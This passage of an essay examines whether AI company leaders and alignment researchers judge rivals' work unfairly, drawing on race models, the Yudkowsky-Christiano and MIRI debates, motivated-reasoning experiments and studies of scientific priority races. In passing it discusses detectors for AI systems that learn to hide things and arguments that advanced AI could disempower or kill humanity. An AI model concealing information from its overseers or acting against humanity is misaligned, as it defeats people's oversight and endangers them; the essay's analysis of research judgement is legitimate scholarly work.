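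In the middle range, two equally rational pairs of firms could face the same risks and profits, and one pair would race while the other held back. The difference would come from what each firm expected the other to do. This is a problem for the view that the race leaves leaders no choice.

Secrecy also does harm in this model, unlike in the older one. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that openness about internal capabilities makes restraint easier to sustain. If they are right, the evaluators that Amodei wants could make promises safer to keep as well as verify them.

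### "Others would do it anyway"

People who hold the race view often argue that if one company stopped, someone else would build the same systems, probably with less care. Some evidence supports the first part of this claim. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, OpenAI announced within hours that it would supply models for classified networks, according to Axios. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Governments make the same argument about countries. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

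The prediction that competitors will keep building can be true just because every company believes it. If each company keeps building because it expects the others to, each will be right about the others. A leader who says "they would do it anyway" may be describing her competitors accurately while they say the same about her.

However, if the heads of three companies each believe that their competitors would be less careful, at least two of them are wrong. Rivalry could explain the mistake, but each leader also knows far more about precautions inside her own company than about those elsewhere, and might honestly give too little credit to work she can't see.

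Amodei (2026) rejects one version of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that by a "race to the top" he means that Anthropic can show that responsible practices are possible and use competition for staff and customers to make other companies adopt them. He does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and this is one of his reasons for calling a pause undesirable. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

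In *What just happened?*, Ngo regards many such arguments as rationalisations. One reply is that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI systems were weak, so researchers could have worked sincerely on both and still made far more progress on capabilities. Drawing attention to AGI would also have tempted some people to race to build it, either because they didn't believe the warnings or because they hoped that getting ahead would give them more influence over safety later. If nobody had a much better option, there may be no mistake for bias to explain.

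This reply explains the outcome better than it explains people's choices. The plan, as Ngo describes it, was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Anyone who knew that capabilities were the easier problem had a strong reason to avoid work that advanced both, yet many researchers did such work in the name of safety. They may have honestly misjudged how much it would speed up capabilities, or they may have wanted to do it anyway and found a reason, and the difficulty of alignment is compatible with either explanation.

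### How bias could make the race worse

The race view assumes that leaders judge their competitors accurately, but much of that judgment is a matter of opinion. Enmity depends partly on what a leader thinks a competitor would do with a safe and very powerful AI. No one has ever had such a system, so there is no record to check this opinion against. A leader who dislikes a competitor could easily overestimate the danger of letting that competitor win. In the example, an unjustified fear that added 0.3 to enmity would do the same damage as an equal increase from wounded pride.

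A competitor's carelessness enters the model separately. Enmity rates only a rival's successful AI, while the risk that the AI fails depends on s. Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on how well precautions work, but the narrow claim is that leaders underrate their rivals' safety work. A small change to the algebra shows what would follow. Suppose the trailing team thinks that the leading team's precautions are only a fraction k as effective as they really are, and the leading team knows this. The trailing team now compares s − Δ with (1 − e)ks, and the leading team's safety becomes

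s = Δ / (1 − k(1 − e))

With the original lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.2 and no pride, if the trailing team underrates the leading team's precautions by 10% (k = 0.9), safety falls from 1 to about 0.71 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 29%. If k is 0.625, safety falls to 0.4, the same level as when pride raised enmity to 0.5. A longer lead of 0.3 would cancel the effect of the 10% error. Bias of this kind is therefore most dangerous in a close race, which is how Amodei describes the present one.

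In *Racing to Ruin*, whether two firms race depends crucially on whether each believes the other would ever stop. Each firm is either rational, and willing to stop under the right conditions, or "crazy", and never stops. If trust is low enough, two rational firms race until disaster strikes, because each expects that stopping first would achieve nothing. With more trust, they may either stop or race, and with a great deal of trust, they are unlikely to race endlessly. In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, racing is unavoidable only if each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%. The numbers are invented, but the illustration gives some reason to think that a mildly unfair opinion of a competitor need not rule out cooperation.

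The race and biased judgement could both affect how a leader behaves. She might respond sensibly to a danger that she has exaggerated because of who poses it. Reports from evaluators inside each company could help to separate the two explanations. If the evaluators found that a competitor's precautions were better than a leader had supposed, an unbiased leader would become more willing to slow down alongside that competitor. If she kept finding new reasons for distrust, her behaviour would be harder to explain by the race alone.

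The race also gives leaders no reason to dismiss safety methods that don't slow them down. A company benefits from making its AI safer without losing speed, whoever invented the method. Amodei offers some evidence that companies see this. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is some evidence against the narrow claim, although Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as an example that others follow. A company might also copy a practice to attract staff while its leaders still underrate the research behind it.

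The race explains still less about the director who told her staff that another group's detector was weaker than it looked. Her group doesn't build powerful AI, and no careless company will overtake her if she admits the detector works. Competition for grants might explain what she tells a funder, but not a low opinion she holds in private. Either her judgement is biased or she really thinks the other group has left the hard part of the problem unsolved.

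## The view that leaders reject rival work because they disagree about the problem

The director has an honest reason to dismiss the other group's detector if she thinks the only hard part is catching an AI that learned on its own to hide things. On the disagreement view, most dismissals in alignment research are of this kind. Leaders expect different things of future AI systems, so they disagree about which results matter and can dismiss rival work without feeling threatened by it.

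Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, has described one effect of such disagreement. He doesn't think four times as many skilled people would finish alignment research in roughly a quarter of the time, as they would in many jobs, because researchers who are able to lead tend to set off in a new direction instead of joining an existing one. He lists five such researchers, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and thinks none of them does much to speed up the others. Helpers might double one leader's pace. In his simplest model, every leader's approach would take 30 years to succeed, so the field would need 30 years however many leaders joined it.

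Soares thinks each new leader will probably take a new direction because there are so many possible approaches and so few people with an intuition strong enough to guide them. He doesn't blame vanity, and he considers the pattern normal and healthy for a young field, though worrying if time is short. He had tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction, without success.

But ambitious rivals would spread out across research agendas in much the same way, because people usually get more credit for founding an agenda than for joining one. So leaders' choice of agenda can't show how fairly they judge one another. The reasons they give for rejecting one another's work are better evidence.

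### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued for years about whether anyone can align systems built with current machine learning methods. In 2018 MIRI published Yudkowsky's objections to one of Christiano's plans, with Christiano's replies. Under the plan, researchers would start with a well-behaved AI too weak to be dangerous. They would have many copies work together to solve problems that no single copy could, and then train a new AI to imitate the group. The new AI would be more capable than the old one and, if all went well, just as well behaved. The researchers would then repeat the process with copies of the new AI.

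Yudkowsky doubted that copies that behaved well individually would also behave well together. He imagined a vast bureaucracy of decent workers who each live for a single day, starting with arithmetic and reaching algebra by the evening. If this bureaucracy somehow designed something using advanced mathematics, no worker would understand the design, so none could tell whether the bureaucracy was using it for good or evil. The workers' decency would therefore have no effect on what the bureaucracy did.

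He also saw a problem with imitation. He liked the idea that an exact copy of a good person would be as good as the person, and said it was why Christiano's thinking still excited him. But imitating something exactly is harder than outdoing it. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy people exactly would therefore probably be cleverer than any of them, and researchers would need this dangerous AI before they had a safe one. If they settled for rougher copies, they could no longer be sure the copies were good.

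Christiano replied that AI systems become misaligned because particular pressures push them that way. He hoped to combine weak systems without introducing those pressures, and wasn't relying on good parts to make a good whole. He agreed that exact imitation was implausible. He planned instead to have a more capable AI inspect the reasoning of a less capable one, and to look for situations in which a system was likely to behave badly. He said he would largely accept that his plan was doomed if Yudkowsky could persuade him that either was impossible. He also suggested finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiments.

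He had his own reasons for his low opinion of MIRI's research, which dealt with the mathematics of idealised reasoners. He expected MIRI to face most of the core difficulties in his plan too, and he thought that studying them in the abstract looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". MIRI's approach might help more if researchers gave up large-scale machine learning altogether, but he thought giving it up would be a very serious handicap.

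Little in this exchange looks like rivalry. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the plan he was criticising. He urged donors to give Christiano as much money as Christiano could use, and admitted that he couldn't name a MIRI paper that worked to align an AGI either. Christiano called the disagreement "almost entirely technical", but he meant that it wasn't political and wasn't discussing anyone's motives. Yudkowsky could still have judged the evidence unfairly, but a leader who felt threatened by a rival would probably not send him donors.

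Their later exchanges were less friendly. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) answered Yudkowsky's list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. He accepted much of it, including that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity and that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people drift towards the easiest research. But he called Yudkowsky's conclusions wildly overconfident.

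- Yudkowsky says that people must align the first sufficiently dangerous AI correctly on the first try. Christiano agrees, but thinks researchers can learn a lot from failures before that point.
- Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, and to speed up alignment research well before it can overpower people.
- Yudkowsky compares training an AI to evolution, which had no plan. Christiano thinks that breeding animals is a closer comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want.
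- MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Christiano doesn't regard this as much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

The last of these reasons is a judgement about MIRI's ability, and a rival might well enjoy making it. It is also relevant, since we learn more about a problem from a failed attempt if the people who made it were likely to succeed. Christiano offered to test the wider disagreement by making predictions against Yudkowsky on any question Yudkowsky thought would favour his own way of thinking.

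Christiano may since have moved towards Yudkowsky's view on one question. In 2022 he thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong to expect sudden jumps in what AI can do. According to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, he later put the chance of a slow transition, in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, at only 40%. If the comment is accurate, he moved closer to the position of an opponent he had criticised in public, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the narrow claim. But the speed of AI progress may have left him little choice.

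### Contempt or a high standard

A harsh verdict on someone's work can express contempt, or it can come from applying a very high standard to everyone. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of published chats and emails, includes an argument in which people at first confused the two. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from September 2021, Yudkowsky said that most work in the field seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". Adam Shimi, another of the five leaders on Soares's list, replied angrily in the comments that people at MIRI had pursued puzzles that happened to fascinate them, called everyone else a faker, and tried nothing else when their own work stalled.

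Ngo offered a more charitable reading. Suppose someone wants to cure ageing, and newcomers say they agree with him but propose to treat cancer with radiotherapy. He could tell them they are missing the main problem without having anything against radiotherapy. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, added that Yudkowsky thought MIRI's own research had also achieved very little compared with what was needed.

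Shimi first took Yudkowsky's verdict to mean that other people's research was worthless and that they only pretended to care about alignment. He later thought Yudkowsky meant that the work might be interesting but didn't bring a solution much closer. He apologised for his tone, which he called needlessly aggressive and focused on status. Another commenter thought the apology was a mistake, and said that Yudkowsky's writing often seemed designed to push other people down and raise his own status. The commenter still allowed that what Yudkowsky said about their work could be true.

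More precisely, one participant predicted that people at MIRI would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than the participant did, and offered to bet on it. Yudkowsky had said that one proposed experiment did not interest him because none of the possible answers had any clear relevance to alignment as he understood it. If today's systems differ from dangerous ones in the ways that matter most, a method could work on today's systems whether or not it would work on later ones. People who believe this can dismiss years of good results without being biased against whoever produced them.

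The series ended with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), in which the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave reasons for being more hopeful. Shah expects AI systems to progress smoothly from shallow rules of thumb to real planning, so systems able to help with alignment research might arrive while they are still fairly safe. Yudkowsky thinks that any AI good enough to make a real difference to alignment would already be dangerous, and that asking for a safe one is like asking for water that isn't wet. Success with today's systems is much more encouraging if Shah is right.

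Yudkowsky also thought other people were more optimistic because they described their plans too vaguely. When asked how powerful the proposed AI would be, they picture it designing microscopic factories, and when asked how safe it would be, they picture it giving a mathematician a hint. People can make this mistake with no reputation at stake, so even if he is right, it doesn't support the narrow claim.

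*List of disagreements in AI safety* says that such disputes often come down to differences in intuition, which outsiders have trouble examining. This is a weakness in the disagreement view, since a leader may reject a rival's work because of a sincere belief about future AI that she formed partly because it made her own work look important. Dai suspected himself of something like this when he looked back on his interest in decision theory.

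### Why motive is a poor argument against a claim

People may try to settle such disputes by asking what each side stands to gain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, whose long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work, so they would have a lot to lose if governments took the book's advice.

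Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want, just as nobody could have predicted from how evolution works that humans would enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object on technical grounds. They reply that evolution can change behaviour only through genes, while training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is more like how a person learns, and people raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest reliably come to condemn it too. They also expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages between harmless and unstoppable, which would give developers time to find and fix problems.

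Neither side disputes that today's chatbots are usually friendly, but they also disagree about how much more likely this is if AI is on course to be safe than if it isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it very weak evidence, because developers trained the chatbots until they said friendly things. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could dismiss any good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

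In early 2026, readers discussing *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum said little about these arguments. Nick Laing called them reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith because Mechanize's business was to speed up AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. Bouchard thought the money would probably dry up if they announced that the risk was very low. Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, answered that these salaries were ordinary in the AI industry, whereas Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

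In the discussion, Barnett said he thought it very unlikely that money had shaped Yudkowsky's views. He accepted that the same charge looked more plausible against him from the outside, but said he had argued against AI risk in public since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company. Yudkowsky said he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice, first in 2001, when he told its main funder that alignment might be a problem. He had also received a gift of cryptocurrency, partly intended to leave him free to change his mind again. A commenter, Nick K., remarked that Barnett had defended himself against a charge of lying, whereas people with motivated reasoning deceive themselves and may even sacrifice a lot to keep doing so.

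Even if all these accusations were true, they would not be evidence about whether training resembles evolution, because people can believe true things for bad reasons. If a motive were enough to discredit an argument, readers would have to reject both sides, even though one side must be right about whether advanced AI will kill everyone. Another commenter, fergusq, asked Laing which parts of the essay he thought came from motivated reasoning. This was more useful than the accusations, because a good answer would have identified a mistake that other people could check. A week into the discussion, Bouchard regretted that only one comment had dealt with the substance of the essay.

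Motive matters more when people have to take someone's word. If the director says that she tried the rival detector herself and it failed, people who can't repeat the trial should care whether she wanted it to fail, but if she says that the other group tested it only on systems trained to hide things, they can check the paper. Motive is also a good reason to look for missing evidence, because a person can mislead others by saying only true things. Laing defended his suspicion by comparing AI companies with tobacco companies, but as Bouchard pointed out, the tobacco companies' history of misconduct is well documented, so nobody has to infer it from what they stood to gain.

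The quarrel was also about money, a different motive from the one in the narrow claim. Barnett thought people's opinions on such subjects depend far more on their friends and social group than on their pay. If so, salaries are a poor guide to who is biased.

### Why the verdicts look alike

Suppose a rival approach to alignment passes a test that it was three times as likely to pass if it works as if it doesn't. A leader who had given the approach a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9, should raise her odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If she is biased and treats the result as only 1.2 times as likely if the approach works as if it doesn't, her odds rise to just 1.2 to 9, or about 12%. An unbiased leader who started at 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, would move to 3 to 24, or about 11%, and so would sound just like the biased leader.

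The two leaders are easier to tell apart with more results. The table assumes that each new result is independent of the others and equally strong.

| Leader | Before | After one result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, starting at 10% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Biased, starting at 10% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Unbiased, starting at 4% | 4% | 11% | 27% | 53% |

By the third result, the unbiased sceptic thinks the approach will probably work, while the biased leader has hardly changed their mind. But alignment researchers seldom get three independent results. If one group ran all three tests on similar systems, the tests could share a weakness and provide little more evidence than one test would.

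It would be quicker to have leaders write down their estimates before the first result. We would then see that the sceptic's odds had tripled, while the biased leader's had risen by only a fifth. This still wouldn't prove bias, because a leader might honestly think the result justified multiplying their odds by only 1.2. People who share Yudkowsky's view of experiments on today's systems would often choose a multiplier close to 1.

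So leaders would also have to say beforehand how likely the approach was to pass the test if it worked, and how likely if it didn't. A leader who answered 60% and 20% would be committed to a likelihood ratio of 3, and one who answered 60% and 50% to a ratio of 1.2. Nobody could accuse the second leader of inventing a low figure after seeing who had succeeded.

These answers also determine how much a failure should change her estimate. If she thinks the approach had a 50% chance of passing even if it doesn't work, then failing the test should lower her estimate only from 10% to about 8%. A leader who answered 60% and 20% should drop to about 5%. If a leader rises only to 12% when a rival succeeds but would fall to 5% when the rival fails, she is using two standards. An onlooker can notice this without knowing which standard is right.

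None of these checks can detect a bias that has already affected a leader's starting estimate. A sceptic might start at 4% because she unfairly dismissed several earlier results. If she treats the next result fairly, she will pass every check and still be too sceptical.

### Experiments that separate beliefs from wishes

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they study political bias. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand explained why two common kinds of experiment can't resolve it. In one, all participants read about the same study, but the experimenters reverse its conclusion for half of them. People usually think better of the study when the conclusion suits their party. But supporters of different parties also start with different beliefs about the facts, so this design is open to the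 same objection as the capital punishment experiment that Kunda reviewed.

In the other kind of experiment, the experimenters attribute the same policy to one party or the other. People tend to prefer it under their own party's name. This may be out of loyalty, but a voter who knows little about a policy can also reasonably guess at its effects from who supports it.

In three follow-up studies in 2021, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured people's factual beliefs and adjusted for them statistically. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, so the objection didn't account for the whole effect. But the effect was no larger among more skilled reasoners, who relied more on their existing factual beliefs. This is a problem for the idea, which Jan put to Ngo's other readers, that intelligent people simply find cleverer justifications for what they want to believe. A brilliant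 researcher who resists a result may be relying more on what she already believes about the facts.

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment in which existing beliefs should make no difference. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), he asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions on political subjects, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question, they gave the number that they thought the right answer was equally likely to be above or below. Then they saw a message that the answer was higher than their number, or that it was lower. The message came from one of two sources, one that sent only true messages and one that sent only false ones, and people estimated the chance that it came from the truthful source. Thaler paid them in a way that rewarded honest estimates.

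Suppose a Republican answers 50 murders per million people and sees the message that the rate was higher. The truthful source would send this message if the rate was above 50, which she considers 50% likely. The lying source would send it if the rate was below 50, which she also considers 50% likely. In symbols, if T means that the source is truthful and L that it lies,

P("higher" | T) / P("higher" | L) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

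so the message gives her no reason to trust the source more or less than before. The same is true of a message that the rate was lower. However extreme her beliefs about crime are, she has already built them into her number.

People nevertheless rated messages favourable to their own party as about nine percentage points more likely to be true than unfavourable ones. Thaler found this kind of bias on subjects including immigration, climate change and gun laws.

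The method relies on people giving their true midpoint. Someone who thought there was a 55% chance that the rate was higher than the midpoint they gave could reasonably give "higher" a 55% chance of being true and "lower" 45%, a ten-point gap without any bias. But this would explain Thaler's result only if people gave numbers less partisan than their real beliefs on one subject after another. A more important limit is that he studied ordinary people's political loyalties, so his result shows that wishes can distort trust in a source but not that professional rivalry does.

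### What a test on alignment researchers would need

The obvious test would be to give researchers the same report, telling half that it came from a group they compete with and half that it came from an equally reputable group that poses no threat to them. The review couldn't be anonymous, because the test measures the effect of the authors' names.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's objection to party labels applies here too. The director may know that the rival group has exaggerated before, and she should then trust its report less. The organisers could allow for some of this by also showing the report under the same two names to researchers who compete with neither group. Suppose the rival's name lowers these researchers' estimates of the chance that the method works by two points, and lowers the estimates of the rival's competitors by eight. The extra six points could come from rivalry, or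 from something that competitors know about the group and other people don't.

To separate those explanations, the organisers could keep the report's authors and evidence the same and change only whose work it credits. Some readers would see a version in which the authors say that their method grew out of the reader's own early papers, and others would see a version that credits someone else's. A fair reader would have little reason to judge the two versions differently, whereas rivalry should make the first more convincing.

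The organisers would have to decide in advance who counted as whose rival, for instance by asking researchers privately whose success would bother them most. They would need unpublished results, because people in such a small field would recognise a published paper even under a different name. They would also have to collect the estimates privately, because public criticism may be only a tactic.

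The organisers would also have trouble finding enough people. Suppose that rivalry lowers researchers' estimates by five points on average, and that their estimates of any one report typically vary by 20 points for other reasons. If each person judged a single report, the organisers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Far fewer than 500 people lead alignment projects. If each leader judged 20 reports, ten under a rival's name and ten under someone else's, about 25 leaders might be enough, but they would probably guess the purpose of the experiment long before finishing.

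A version of Thaler's experiment would avoid some of these difficulties, since nobody would have to believe a false name. The organisers could arrange a new trial of the rival detector and ask the director for her median estimate of the share of hidden facts it would catch, meaning the figure she thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below. If she said 40%, they would then show her a message that the detector had done better or worse than that, from a source that might be lying. Her estimate already reflects her doubts about the detector, so she should trust either message equally. If she trusted "worse" more than "better", the organisers would repeat the exercise with a detector from a group that was no threat to her. She would be a pessimist if she was readier to believe bad news about everyone's detectors, but if she did so only with her rival's, her views on what makes alignment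 hard could not easily explain why.

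## The view that competition for credit does more good than harm

Even if an experiment like this showed that the director is unfair to her rival, the field might still be better off with her. She has spent seven years on one hard problem, she looks for flaws in other people's papers unpaid, and she won't drop her approach just because another one looks more promising this year. Defenders of competition for credit think a field gains more from ambition like hers than it loses from her unfair verdicts.

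### Credit as a reward

The sociologist Robert Merton asked in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) why scientists have fought so bitterly over who discovered something first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. He doubted that vanity was the whole explanation, because modest people got into these fights too, as did bystanders with nothing to gain. He thought they were defending a rule of their profession. Scientists give a discovery away when they publish it, and can keep only the recognition for making it.

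The priority rule is the convention that credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, even if someone else was only a week behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended the rule as a way of getting researchers to work where they will do the most good. Making the same discovery twice usually brings society little extra benefit, and a researcher who expects to come second and get no credit has a reason to work on something else.

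### How ambition can divide the work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule by one of two methods. They all agree that the first method is more likely to work. If each of them therefore uses it and it fails, nobody has tried the other. Kitcher then imagined a neighbouring country whose chemists only want to win a prize for the discovery. Some of them switch to the less promising method, because they would have fewer competitors for the prize if it worked. In one version of the model, they divide roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects. If the methods would have a 50% and a 30% chance of success with unlimited effort, about five chemists in eight would use the better one. The chemists competing for the prize can therefore be more likely to find the structure than those who all use the better method.

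Some invented numbers show how this could work for four alignment researchers who must choose between approaches A and B.

| People on the approach | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Two | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Three | 0.62 | |
| Four | 0.65 | |

If all four work on A, the chance of a solution is 0.65. If one of them moves to B, and the two approaches succeed or fail independently, both fail with probability 0.38 × 0.75 = 0.285, so the chance of at least one solution rises to 0.715. Moving a second person to B would lower it to about 0.70, so the best division is three on A and one on B.

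Now suppose the researchers care only about credit. The members of a successful team share the credit equally, and if both teams succeed, each team gets half. A researcher who stays on A with the other three can expect 0.65 / 4 = 0.1625 of the credit. If she moves to B, she gets all of it when only B succeeds and half when both do, so she can expect

0.25 × 0.38 + ½ × 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.1725

and she moves. Nobody follows her. Each of the three people left on A can now expect about 0.18, and would get only about 0.12 by joining her on B. Selfishness has produced exactly the division that gives the best chance of a solution.

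However, a researcher who cared only about solving the problem would also move, because moving would raise the chance of a solution from 0.65 to 0.715. Kitcher recognised that perfect altruists wouldn't need a prize, but he was interested in what real, imperfectly altruistic people might do. Many people went into AI safety because they feared a catastrophe, so ambition may do less for this field than for chemistry. A funder such as Coefficient Giving can also pay someone to try B.

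Kitcher also found a use for stubbornness. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that no force was strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and they were right that continents move. A director who overrates her own approach may similarly keep a good idea alive. But she can also do this without bias, by believing that a rival's approach is more likely to work, telling funders so, and continuing with her own because she thinks somebody should pursue it.

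### Where the argument is weaker for alignment

The chemists in Kitcher's model know how likely each method is to succeed and how many people are using it. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg argue that such models are too fragile to show that the priority rule divides work in the best way. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of their project, slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how the researchers in the models behave.

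A small error in judgment would change the outcome of the four-person example too. The researcher moves to B only if she thinks one person would have at least a 23.6% chance of success there. The true figure is 25%, so she stays on A if she underrates B by two percentage points.

Kitcher noticed that the division of work can also fail when an approach achieves little until several people work on it. Nobody gains by being the first to join, so a large community can get stuck on a single method. He suggested that laboratory directors could solve this by moving their whole teams at once. This may well be right, but it makes the division of work depend on the directors' opinions of approaches other than their own, and according to the narrow claim, those are the opinions they get wrong.

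Strevens's defence works best when a second success adds little, but in alignment a second success could be worth a great deal, because a company would be safer with two good methods that might fail for different reasons. The company would also want someone to check that the first method works. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the case for the priority rule assumes findings will replicate, but the rule discourages people from trying to replicate them. In the director's case, the most useful next study might be a test of the rival detector on a system that learned on its own to hide things, but whoever ran it would probably get less credit than the people who built the detector.

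A young field may nevertheless need prestige. Alignment has few settled tests of success and hardly any traditional career paths, so the respect of other researchers is one of the main rewards for good work. If useful progress earned no respect, fewer people would attempt it. But respected researchers also decide what counts as useful progress. Newcomers can then win respect by doing the kind of research that established researchers already like, and once they have it, they judge the next newcomers by the same standard.

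If that happens, competition for credit will concentrate people on one approach instead of spreading them across several. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* describes a similar problem in academic publishing. Researchers can choose safe working assumptions that are likely to lead to publishable papers or riskier ones that might lead to a breakthrough, and reviewers probably prefer papers that share their own assumptions. Famous researchers may also discourage newcomers, since economists have found that outsiders contribute more to a field after one of its stars dies.

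### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei's "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, relies on their ambition. In a podcast interview in July 2025, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had been the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the precautions a company will take as its models become more capable, and said that it wanted others to follow (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He also described Anthropic's published safety research as a public good.

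OpenAI and Google DeepMind later followed with policies of the same general kind. Some evidence also suggests that customers reward restraint. Axios reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had risen to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. Some of those customers may have approved of the refusal, though others may just have seen the company in the news.

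The same events also count against the idea, because OpenAI made a deal with the military, so Anthropic's refusal won it customers but didn't keep AI out of classified networks. Companies can also follow one another in becoming less cautious, now that both Anthropic and OpenAI have made some of their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thought that all AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years, and he thought the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

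A spokesperson for the chipmaker Nvidia made a nearly opposite complaint, telling Fortune in 2025 that Amodei's calls for regulation amounted to lobbying against open-source AI, and that this would make AI less safe and was not a race to the top. Amodei said it was an "outrageous lie" that he wanted to control the industry because he believed only he could build AI safely. Anthropic's habit of publishing its safety methods fits his denial, since it would have little reason to share them with companies he thought could never use them well.

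A race to the top can reward only what customers and recruits can see. They can see whether a company has published a policy or turned down a contract, but they can't tell whether its alignment methods would work on a much more capable system. Competing on safety also gives every company a reason to persuade people that the others are less safe. Amodei said in the same interview that he helped found Anthropic because a company's leaders must be sincere and trustworthy for its safety work to succeed. A leader who recruits people by saying her company is the trustworthy one will find this easier if she thinks poorly of the others, though Amodei may be right about what safety work requires and may have judged his former colleagues correctly.

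### What racing does to the quality of research

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They upload their results to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality. Anyone can therefore compare two teams' work without asking either team's rivals. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the archive to find out how competition to publish first affects research.

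Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, estimated how important each structure would have looked before anyone began work on it. Teams were 60% more likely to race for structures near the top of this scale than for those near the bottom. Scientists finished the important structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are just harder to work on by looking at government-funded groups whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups had less reason to race, since only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. The quality of the groups' structures fell less steeply as the proteins became more important, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop in quality.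 In a separate survey, researchers from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project if they thought it was very competitive.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run new experiments. Hill and Stein estimate the cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Alignment researchers might accept a similar tradeoff if they thought time was short, because a rough method two months early could be better than a good one that came too late. The tradeoff is much worse if a company relies on the rough method before anyone improves it. Without anything like the archive's quality scores, people might not know that the method needed improving.

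Scientists rush to try to win, so none of this shows that they misjudge one another's work. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), is more relevant because it compares what scientists fear from their rivals with what actually happens to them. It examines 1,611 races in which separate teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them knew about the others' results. Papers from the beaten teams received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, or 44% of the two papers' combined total, so coming second still had considerable value.

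In a survey, 822 structural biologists predicted, on average, that a paper beaten to publication would get 59% fewer citations, a much larger loss than the actual one. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%.

Fears like these could stop the four alignment researchers from dividing their work. Suppose the researcher who is thinking of moving to B expects to finish second whenever both approaches succeed. If she would then get 44% of the credit, her expected credit on B is about 0.163, barely more than the 0.1625 she can expect on A. But if she believes in the 59% penalty, she expects only 29% for finishing second. Her expected credit on B then falls to 0.14, so she stays on A.

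Hill and Stein also found behaviour that the narrow claim would not predict. Teams that lost a race partway through their experiments took 1.4 years longer to complete their projects than teams that lost later, and they often added more structures and more analysis of what the protein does. They were also more likely to use the winner's structure to help solve their own. Losing evidently didn't stop them from recognising a rival's good work. But they had objective evidence of the quality of the winner's structure, and they would have harmed themselves by ignoring it. The director who rejects the detector has no such evidence of its quality.

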